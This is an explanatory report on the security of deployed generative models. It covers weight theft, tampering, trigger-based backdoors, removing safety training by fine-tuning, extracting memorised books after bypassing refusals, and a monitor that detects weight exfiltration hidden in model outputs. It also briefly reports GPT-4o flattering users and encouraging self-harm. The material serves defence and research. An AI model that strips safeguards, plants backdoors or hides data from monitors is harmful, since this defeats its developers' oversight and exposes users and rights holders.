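# Theft, tampering, backdoors and data leakage in deployed generative models, hosted and self-hosted

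## What has to be trusted when a generative model is deployed?

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images, sound or code in response to a request. Developers make one by training a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, on many examples. The most familiar kind is the large language model (LLM), which responds to a piece of text, called the prompt, with more text. Deploying a model means putting it into use, mostly by people who had no part in building it. Those people usually depend on several parties besides the developer, such as the website that distributes the model, the programmers who wrote the software that runs it, the company that owns the computers, and the companies that carry the network traffic. Each of these parties has some access to the model or to what people type into it, and users often don't know who they are.

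### What a model consists of

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. Together with the architecture, which fixes how those numbers combine, they determine what the model does. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) explains that ordinary software holds a sensitive item at a particular place in memory, whereas a neural network spreads knowledge over countless weighted connections. Someone who opens the model's file finds billions of numbers and cannot tell whether anybody has changed a few thousand of them without a trusted original for comparison. For this reason, OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks for language models, describes models as "binary black boxes".

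Inference means running a trained model to turn an input into an output. It does not change the weights, so a prompt becomes part of the model only if somebody later trains on it. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights, and it is how organisations outside the AI industry usually get a model of their own. Chrapek, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues observe in *Fortify Your Foundations* (2024) that training from scratch is not worth the money for a bank, a hospital or an insurer. Such organisations fine-tune a public model or use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up passages in their own documents and adds them to each prompt. Fine-tuning can also produce an adapter, a small separate file of extra weights that attaches to an existing model. OWASP warns that a malicious adapter compromises the model it is attached to.

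Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which makes the file smaller and slightly changes the model. The size follows from a short calculation:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Qwen, the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, lists 27 billion parameters for Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) from August 2026. Stored at 16 bits each, the weights take up 27 billion × 16 ÷ 8 bytes, or 54 gigabytes (GB). At 8 bits they take up 27 GB, and at 4 bits 13.5 GB. Running the model takes a little more memory, because the machine also has to hold intermediate results and files quantized to fewer bits tend to keep some weights at higher precision. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8*, a guide from a company that makes tools for running models locally, gives totals of 56 GB at 16 bits, 31 GB at 8 bits and 16 to 19 GB at 4 bits. The smallest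 version runs on a good gaming graphics card.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, is at the other end of the scale. In *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, written for the Chinese technology site ITHome, 问舟 (2026) put its weights at about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, and noted that being free to download a model does not mean being able to run it. An organisation that wants the largest models will therefore usually have to use, and trust, somebody else's machines.

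### The hands it passes through

According to the Coalition for Secure AI, a language model goes through at least three stages: initial training, fine-tuning, and deployment into applications. A different team typically handles each stage, and the weights are stored between stages. If the storage permissions are loose or the cryptographic signing is weak, an insider could alter the weights, which would affect every application built on them.

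A developer that sells access to its model copies the weights privately to its own servers or to those of a cloud company under contract. A developer of an open-weight model uploads them to a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face from which anyone can download them. *Lifting the Veil on the Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sorts the people around such a site by role, including the administrators of a model's page, who hold a good deal of power because they accept changes, manage versions and let in new contributors. Someone downloading a model has little to check it against. A published model normally comes with a model card, a page describing it, but OWASP stresses that the card guarantees nothing about where the file came from. An attacker could take over a supplier's account or open one with a similar name.

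Many users download a third party's quantized copy instead of the developer's own file. One such copy, Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-27B-GGUF*, has more than 3,600 likes on Hugging Face. Its users trust Unsloth as well as Alibaba. The information available about a copy's quality varies. The card for Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-27B-FP8*, an 8-bit version, describes its performance as nearly identical to the original's. Another quantized copy of the same model, listed by the inference company FriendliAI, comes with a caveat that its maker checked only that the answers were coherent and correct, and did not benchmark it against the original weights. Both are honest descriptions of ordinary engineering. Huang and colleagues are concerned that an attacker who compromised a quantization or conversion program could degrade every model that passed through it, or plant malicious behaviour.

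The next component is the serving software, which loads the weights into memory, accepts requests and sends back answers. vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open-source examples. This software and the libraries it depends on must handle both the weights and the text of every request. It usually runs alongside other components. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) defines an LLM system as a set of components that can include a user interface, databases and modules that process inputs and outputs. Some of those modules are safety filters, and the Coalition for Secure AI raises the possibility that an attacker could gain control of a filter and switch it off only for chosen users, so that monitoring shows nothing unusual.

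All of this runs on a machine that has an owner and administrators and is sometimes shared with other customers. The user's input reaches the machine over a network, and the user normally sees only the answer.

### Three arrangements

Suppose a hospital wants a model that lets a doctor generate a one-page summary of several weeks of notes when a patient goes home. The notes contain names, diagnoses and medication, and a summary that leaves out an allergy could hurt someone. The hospital may also want to fine-tune the model on past notes so that the summaries follow its conventions.

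The hospital could buy a hosted service, also known as inference-as-a-service. It sends each note over the internet to a provider, which runs the model and returns the summary. The hospital never holds the weights. This takes the least work and gives access to the strongest models, many of which their developers offer only this way. The hospital has to rely on the provider's word and a contract for what happens to a note after it arrives. Chrapek and colleagues consider such promises, for instance that a provider will not train on customers' data, often insufficient for banks, insurers and healthcare. Other companies may also be involved. The provider may rent its machines, and some customers go through a broker such as OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many models. *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), an article in China's *People's Daily*, reports that Chinese models on OpenRouter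 accounted for 119.1 trillion tokens (word fragments) in a single week of November 2026.

The hospital could instead run an open-weight model on machines rented from a cloud provider. It would then choose the exact version of the model, decide who may log in and keep its own records. But the notes and the weights would still be in the memory of a computer that belongs to another company. Many organisations choose this arrangement because suitable hardware is scarce and expensive.

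The hospital could instead buy the hardware and keep it in its own building. It would then no longer have to trust a cloud provider, but it would still have to trust the model's developer, the hub, whoever quantized the file and whoever wrote the serving software. The hospital's IT department would have to secure the machine, which it may do better or worse than a large cloud company. For a model the size of Qwen3.8-27B, the purchase is modest; Unsloth says a Mac with 24 GB of memory is enough for the 4-bit version.

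People use "self-hosted" for both of the last two arrangements. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose release TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) covered on 4 December, is designed for local deployment. Yet oaoage's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) includes Amazon's and Google's clouds and Hugging Face's own rented endpoints among the ways to run it, with Dell hardware as the option for an organisation's own premises. 人民日报 likewise presents both local servers and private clouds as attractions for users with strict privacy needs. If a supplier tells the hospital that a product is self-hosted, the hospital learns at most who is in charge of the software, and still has to ask whose machine it runs on. With managed cloud services, even the answer about software is only partly true, because the cloud provider also looks after some of it.

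### Four kinds of harm

Theft here means taking a copy of the weights, which the owner may not notice because the original stays in place. An unmodified open-weight model can't meaningfully be stolen, but a version fine-tuned on patient notes can. Moia and colleagues point to studies in which models memorised parts of their training data, and private data used in fine-tuning is exposed in the same way. A thief who copied the hospital's fine-tuned weights might be able to extract fragments of real notes from them.

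Corruption is any change or damage that makes the model behave differently from the one the hospital chose. Sabotage can cause it, and so can a faulty conversion or a provider's attempt to save money. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that altering a few weights may have no noticeable effect until some threshold, where behaviour shifts dramatically.

A backdoor is a change to a model that its maker intends to keep hidden. The model behaves normally until a particular condition occurs. This condition is called the trigger, and it could be a rare phrase in the prompt. The hospital can detect ordinary corruption that makes summaries worse in general by testing the model on a few hundred old notes, but this test will not reveal a backdoor whose trigger does not occur in those notes.

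Leakage occurs when training data, prompts or answers reach someone who should not have them. Chrapek and colleagues imagine a person who uploads medical documents after an accident, and an insurer that processes them with a cloud-based model. Weeks later, someone types a certain sequence of characters into a public model, and it outputs the person's name, address, social security number and health history. Somebody had either stolen the documents or trained on them, and neither required copying the insurer's model.

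### Who might attack, and whom the defender trusts

A threat model specifies what needs protection, who might attack it and whom the defender trusts. The one in Chrapek and colleagues' paper has three actors. The cloud provider owns the machines, the model provider offers a service based on a model, and the user sends requests to that service. Model providers include AI companies such as OpenAI, but the paper concentrates on organisations that, like the hospital, put an adapted public model on rented machines. There, the hospital is the model provider and its doctors are the users. If the hospital bought a hosted service instead, it would itself be a user.

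The paper groups the dangers by the attacker's aim. Eavesdroppers, who want the model or the data, might be a rogue system administrator, an intruder or another tenant (a customer who shares the same machines). From a position in the network or the system, they can copy weights or prompts, query the model in the background to extract private information, or collect its inputs and outputs to train a model of their own. According to the paper, the gains could be large and the risk to the thief is low, because such activity is hard to spot at scale. Tamperers are much the same people, but they alter the weights, the output or the user's context to disrupt the service.

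Chrapek and colleagues treat misconduct by the cloud provider as a separate category because the company acts in an organised way and for commercial reasons. The provider might train other models on customers' data, quantize a customer's model without permission to save on computing, or lower the model's accuracy so that the customer moves to a newer product.

The paper assumes that the model provider can trust only the hardware. The operating system, the network, the administrators and the cloud company all count as potentially hostile. The user is assumed to trust the model provider, on the grounds that people already trust their bank, hospital or employer. These assumptions lead naturally to the paper's proposed remedy, confidential computing, in which hardware encrypts and isolates a program's memory. Four of the six authors work at Intel, which makes the processors in question, so the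 trust in hardware deserves separate scrutiny.

The model fits the hospital on rented machines well and the other two arrangements less well. A hospital that buys a hosted service has to trust the company running the model, and the paper concedes that this trust is hard to remove, because the provider would have to open up code that gives it a competitive advantage. The paper also assumes that the model provider has already chosen the weights, and its proposed check confirms that the cloud is running exactly that file. If the hospital had picked a backdoored file from a hub, the check would still pass and the backdoored model would run in protected memory.

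The network operator should also be listed separately, although Chrapek and colleagues treat the network simply as one more thing not to trust. The operator may be an internet company, the hospital's own network team or a firm that runs a gateway in front of the service. Encryption normally hides the text from all of them, but they can still see who is communicating, when, and roughly how much. That protection ends where the encrypted connection ends. In large installations this is often at a gateway or a load balancer (a device that spreads requests over several machines), and whoever controls it can read the text.

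The table lists the parties by what they can technically reach, whatever their contracts allow.

| Party | Weights | Prompts and answers | Where the party is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Creates them; can change them up to release | Only if it also runs the service | All three arrangements |
| Model hub, converters and quantizers | Can alter or replace a copy before download | No direct access | Wherever the model is open-weight |
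| Authors of serving software | Their code loads them | Their code handles them | All three arrangements |
| Operator of a hosted service | Holds them | Handles them as plain text | Hosted service |
| Cloud provider | Memory and disks, unless hardware isolates them | The same | Rented machines; hosted services that rent theirs |
| Other tenants | None, unless the separation between customers fails | The same | Rented machines; hosted service |
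| Network operator | Transfers without encryption | Timing and size; the text where encryption ends | All three, though a hospital may run its own internal network |
| The hospital's own administrators | Full access on own machines; on rented ones, whatever the cloud provider's controls permit | The same; with a hosted service, whatever passes through hospital systems | All three, but weights only when self-hosting |
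| Users | None; they see outputs | Their own | All three arrangements |

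## What can someone do with the weights that an interface does not allow?

Most people use a generative model through an interface, either a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. The weights stay on the provider's machines. Someone with a copy of the weights, whether publicly downloaded or stolen, can run the model without the provider.

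The American research organisation RAND (2024) singles out the weights for protection because they combine the computing time, data and improvements in method that make a leading model expensive to train. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids these costs, but still needs the architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power for inference. RAND put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

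### Control over a copy

The provider of a hosted model handles every request, so it can log what customers type, refuse a request, limit how many requests an account may send, suspend the account, and update or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when the paper was written. If evaluators had found a similar fault in it, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but every existing copy would have kept working.

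A local copy also runs without a provider's supervision. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a cloud provider's refusal rules, terms of service and usage logs do not carry over to it. The person running it needs no account and leaves no record with a provider, so investigators have less evidence if something harmful happens. The same lack of outside oversight provides privacy, which is why a hospital that wants to keep patients' notes in its own building would hold a copy.

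Removing a model from Hugging Face or GitHub is a significant barrier to many casual misusers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts from over 30 countries. But people who saved the weights can keep using them or upload them elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern because released weights cross borders and nobody can recall them.

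A developer's last chance to intervene therefore comes before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings, then more people got access through an API, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A developer has no such chance to intervene when weights are stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, although RAND had already counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model.

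### Removing the safeguards

Hosted models usually have two kinds of protection against misuse. Separate programs filter the prompts and answers, and the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests. Someone who runs their own copy can leave out the filters. Removing the refusals takes more work because they are part of the weights, but fine-tuning can do it.

Someone with the weights can remove a model's safety training, and even early attempts took little money or data. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes early experiments in which one group undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing and another removed a model's safeguards with roughly 100 training examples. These figures come from an older generation of models, and researchers have since proposed dozens of defences.

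In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with published defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each combination of model and tampering, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how far the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering.

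Without the limit on lost ability, Qwen3-8B dropped from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, and a model in that state may agree to a harmful request without being able to help much. Some models were permissive before any tampering, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct, which scored 0.64. The main tests covered only models of up to 8 billion parameters, but greater size did not protect the models in a smaller trial, where Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93.

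The defences mostly failed. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the protected model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the unprotected model. After the researchers tuned Booster, it cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 under a deliberately weakened attack. Under the full attack, no version of either defence tuned this way kept harmfulness below 0.82.

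Casper and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from earlier work. Inventors of a defence often report that it withstood training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attacked such defences, the best held for only several hundred steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better, because fine-tuning cannot easily teach a model what it never learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates this as ten times as effective as defences added after training. Some filtered models have resisted thousands of fine-tuning steps, but Casper and colleagues note that an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also describe a model that had no knowledge of biological threats but could answer questions about them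 when its prompt included a relevant textbook or scientific paper. One attempt at filtering, tested on gpt-oss, did not work at all. Filtering also does little to protect simpler behaviour such as refusing requests, which Hossain and colleagues tested.

An organisation can unintentionally remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. In the same benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness score of 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless data, compared with 0.85 after malicious tampering. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its discharge notes cannot assume that the model will still refuse the requests it refused before.

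### Recovering memorised text

Models can reproduce some of their training text word for word. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open-weight models to measure how much of 200 specific books they had memorised. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated on file-sharing networks and that several developers used for training. The researchers picked half of the 200 at random and chose the rest to include popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

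They moved through each book about ten characters at a time. At each position they gave the model 50 tokens of the real text and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

probability of the passage = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token, given everything before it. The product shrinks quickly, so even at 90% per token, the whole passage has a probability of only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. To check whether passages could reach this threshold by chance, they ran the same test on books published after the Llama models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near the threshold.

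Holding the weights makes this kind of measurement much easier. The researchers could run the model once on each passage and read off the probabilities. Someone who could see only finished answers would need about a thousand attempts, on average, to get a passage with a probability of 0.1% once, and a provider might notice the attempts.

Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books, but there were large exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but passages it had at least a 1% chance of reproducing covered 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers suing Meta, the figure was 0.38%. Cooper and colleagues then gave the model the first few words of *Harry Potter* and, with a little help at the chapter breaks, got almost the entire book. Its similarity to the original was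 0.992, where 1 would be a perfect match.

An interface makes it harder to extract books from a model but does not prevent it. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover books from four hosted models in August and September 2025. The table gives their results for the same *Harry Potter* book.

| Hosted model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the requests to continue the text |
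|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model, so the table is not a ranking. Gemini and Grok complied with a direct request, while Claude and GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers bypassed their refusals. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter. For most of the other books in copyright, the share was 10% or less. The researchers told the four companies in September and waited 90 days before publishing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface by the end of November, but the method still worked on some of the systems in December.

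These providers could change their filters or retire a model after the warning. Meta can do neither with the copies of Llama 3.1 70B that people have already downloaded, which will still contain *Harry Potter*.

### Preparing attacks on the model and its relatives

A customer of a hosted service sees the answer and perhaps a few token probabilities. Someone with the weights can record every intermediate result, calculate how a small change to the prompt would affect the output, and repeat these measurements as often as the hardware allows. Tse and colleagues argue that auditors of open-weight models also need full access to weights and internal states, because attackers will have it.

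Studying one model can also help someone attack another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that malicious actors may use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, which would be harder to find through an interface because providers monitor and control its use. It gives no figure for how often this succeeds. The risk seems greatest when the two models are closely related, because developers who build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws. If the hospital fine-tunes Qwen3.8-27B and lets doctors use it only through an internal web page, an outsider cannot download the hospital's version but can download the original and practise attacks on it. How well those attacks work on the hospital's version would depend on how much the fine-tuning had changed.

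Internal access does not make every attack stronger. One of the methods that Hossain and colleagues tested alters a model's intermediate values as it runs, without changing the weights. On models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, it increased harmfulness much less than fine-tuning on harmful data did.

### Changing a model and passing it on

A person who has altered a model can publish the result. Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers into four groups, from ordinary users who never modify weights to well-resourced organisations with the means of a model developer. They consider the connection between these groups more important than any single group. A skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the altered version, which many ordinary users can then use simply by downloading it.

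Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. They also report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Hugging Face and similar sites prohibit some of these models but struggle to identify them reliably among so many uploads.

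Redistribution also makes it hard to tell where a model or its output came from. A hosted provider can add a hidden watermark to everything its model generates, but anyone running a copy can switch off a watermark that separate software adds, and can often use fine-tuning to remove one built into the weights. An altered copy might also contain a backdoor that its new publisher added, and after several rounds of modification in different countries, it can be hard to establish who is responsible for what.

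### How large the advantage is in practice

A copy of the weights is useful only to someone who can run the model. Kimi-K3.1-Pro is far too large for a home computer, though anyone can rent a larger machine by the hour, and serving such a model to many users also takes engineering skill. Tse and colleagues conclude that for the largest open-weight models the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors. These hardware and skill requirements limit who can misuse a model more than what they can do with it, and they offer little protection for smaller models such as Qwen3.8-27B, which run on home computers.

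Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, so an interface can allow some of what a copy of the weights allows. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private version and runs it on its own servers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment that removed a closed model's protections in this way. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports experiments that fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through their APIs, along with the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1, and then tested recall of 81 books. All three models refuse direct requests for long excerpts, but the experiments found that fine-tuning led them to reproduce memorised text word for word.

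A provider that offers fine-tuning through an interface still keeps much of the control. In their survey, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) assume that customers choose only the data. The provider can inspect or filter the examples, decides how the training runs, and can monitor or shut down the finished model. Detection is imperfect, because harmless data can also weaken safeguards and harmful examples barely affect how well the model does its intended task. But even when detection fails, the customer never receives a copy of the weights to keep or pass on.

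Stealing a model that is already public gains a thief nothing, so RAND excludes such models from its analysis. The hospital's fine-tuned version may hold fragments of patients' notes, but the book experiments do not show how likely that is. Cooper and colleagues link memorisation to duplication in the training data, where a famous novel appears in many places but a discharge note might appear only once. However, fine-tuning often repeats a small set of examples many times. In their experiments, Huang, Hu and colleagues went through 1,000 examples 20 times. The hospital would have to test its own model to find out how much it had memorised, and until then it would be safer to protect the fine-tuned weights as carefully as the notes.

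## How could weights be taken from the machines that run them?

A machine that runs a model has to hold the weights in memory to answer requests, so the developer cannot make them completely inaccessible. Anyone who can read that memory, or who finds a copy of the weights elsewhere, can take them. The thief then has to move a very large amount of data out of the building or over the network before someone notices and stops the theft.

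### RAND's attack list and security levels

RAND's 2024 report provides a widely used framework for these risks. It lists 38 attack vectors, or methods that could bring a thief closer to the weights, and sorts them into nine categories.

| Category | Attack vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the victim has not patched |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
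| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in the login software |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less protected copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's outputs |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretapping |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Breaking into a data centre |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Compromising a supplier |
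| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or extorting an employee |

Most of these methods are familiar from other computer crime and from espionage. The breach of the password manager LastPass, for example, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a patch became available. RAND warns that strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, so a company with secure software can still lose its weights to an employee who takes a bribe.

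The framework divides attackers into five levels of operational capacity, from amateurs to the most capable states, and defines a security level (SL) to match each one. Each SL includes the measures of the SLs below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
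| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through a restricted interface; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on the rate of output; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storage; eight independent layers |

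To decide which measures belonged at which level, the researchers interviewed 32 experts (the report's conclusion says 31). Fourteen of them worked at leading AI companies and six in national security roles in government. The experts rated how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each method in a single operation, from 1 for low feasibility to 5 for high. They assumed the victim was an average technology company with only commonplace protection. An attack counted as successful if it helped the thief towards the weights, even if several more steps remained.

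The published scores roughly represent the middle of opinion after several rounds of feedback and some workshops, so a score of 4 cannot be read as a probability. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weaker kinds of attacker and higher for at least one of the two strongest. A company could reasonably ignore those eight only if it is worried about criminals but not states.

The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They disagreed about side channels and about whether attackers have large stocks of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker). They mostly agreed that nobody knew much about the AI-specific methods. Their opinions on defence also diverged towards the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND wrote in 2024 that no organisation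 could yet achieve SL5.

The framework covers only theft, copying and imitation of the weights, not their integrity, so reaching a high level gives no direct assurance that nobody has altered the model.

### What the leading developers say about their own level

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, summarises a *Financial Times* report of 4 December. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, the level at which a developer should be able to keep out organised criminals. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, says the same report placed them below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, and Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems.

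According to Faisal, Anthropic wrote in an August 2026 risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. The company said its current safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of zero-days. It added that no leading developer met that bar.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, the security standard for its more capable models, according to the public change log for its policy on managing severe risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. After the change, it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working under a state's influence. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so the two standards are not equivalent, despite the shared number.

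Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company now considers some of its earlier commitments sensible only if competitors match them, and gives a RAND security level as an example. The new policy names SL4 in its recommendations to the industry, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In the version of its framework that AI Lab Watch reviewed, Google DeepMind likewise recommended levels from roughly SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model could do. It reserved SL4 for the point at which AI does AI research with humans basically out of the loop. The framework gave no details of how the company would reach these levels.

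### Known leaks and break-ins

In the best-known losses of weights, people who had legitimately received a copy leaked it, so nobody had to break into the developer's computers. Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and in early March somebody put a copy online for anyone to download. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of its models. RAND's count of leaked leading models is based on press coverage of these two cases.

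There is still no comparable public case of a break-in, and the incidents reported during 2026 were of other kinds. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes how, in April 2026, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. The group used the model, which is different from holding a copy of it.

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. They reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the intrusion did not expose weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk.

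In the same month, police arrested an OpenAI engineer they accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that the company saw no sign of access to model weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty.

Weights consist of billions of numbers, too many to read aloud, so a hidden microphone is a poor tool for stealing them. It could, however, capture knowledge of how to build a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to this kind of knowledge and lists 44 ways to take it. The paper notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough, and that the knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's memories. Weights are easier to guard because they are large and stored in a limited number of places.

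The lack of a publicly known break-in is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### How size slows a thief down

Even after a successful break-in, an intruder who has only the network to work with needs time. The basic calculation is:

days needed = size of the weights ÷ data that can leave unnoticed per day

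An intruder who controls a server that answers customers could try to hide stolen data among the answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, studied how to limit this. In their example, a model of 1 terabyte (TB) runs on a service that sends out 1,000 GB a day. If the intruder could use all of that traffic, the weights would be gone in about a day. If a check on the answers leaves less than 0.5% of it usable, the intruder can move at most 5 GB a day:

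1,000 GB ÷ 5 GB per day = 200 days

The paper gives the daily traffic as "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits. A thousand gigabits is only 125 GB, and at that rate the unprotected theft would take eight days. The paper's estimate of about one day is correct only if the unit is gigabytes.

The check works because the weights, the prompt and the software's random numbers almost completely determine a model's answer. A separate, trusted server reruns a random selection of past requests with the same random numbers and compares the results. Rounding differences between machines cause a few honest mismatches, and an intruder who wants to avoid detection has to hide information within that small variation. The 0.5% is an upper limit on how much information could be hidden there, whatever method the intruder used. The same comparison can reveal bugs or a swapped model.

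The trusted server can repeat a random sample of requests instead of all of them. If 1% of messages carry stolen data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, because 0.99⁴⁶⁰ is about 0.01.

The paper is less clear about how many false alarms the check would raise. The abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻² (1%), while the list of contributions in the body gives 10⁻²% (0.01%). The rate is per token, so for answers of 500 tokens, the longest in the tests, 1% would mean about five false alarms per answer, and 0.01% would mean about one in every 20 answers. The paper's charts plot the rate in percent, which suggests the lower figure is correct, but a security team would want to confirm this before relying on the check.

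Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real conversations, and the 0.5% figure comes from the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B. A big commercial service may be harder to check because its answers may have more ordinary variation, which gives an intruder more room to hide data. When the researchers sent one request to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same random seed, the answers branched at about 5% of positions, compared with 0.2% for Llama-3.1-8B on their own machine.

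The 200-day figure also depends on the intruder having no other way to get the weights out. The researchers assume that nobody can tamper with the logs or the trusted server, exploit side channels or steal the hardware. Their check would not detect a developer who uses a valid login to copy the weights to outside storage. It also would not protect backups. A thief who finds an encrypted backup on a poorly guarded system needs only the key from the main servers, and a key is small enough to get past almost any limit on traffic.

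Under those assumptions, a 200-day delay is useful because it gives the security team months to find the intruder. A model that takes months or years to steal may also have lost much of its value by the time the thief has all of it.

### How much smaller stolen weights can become

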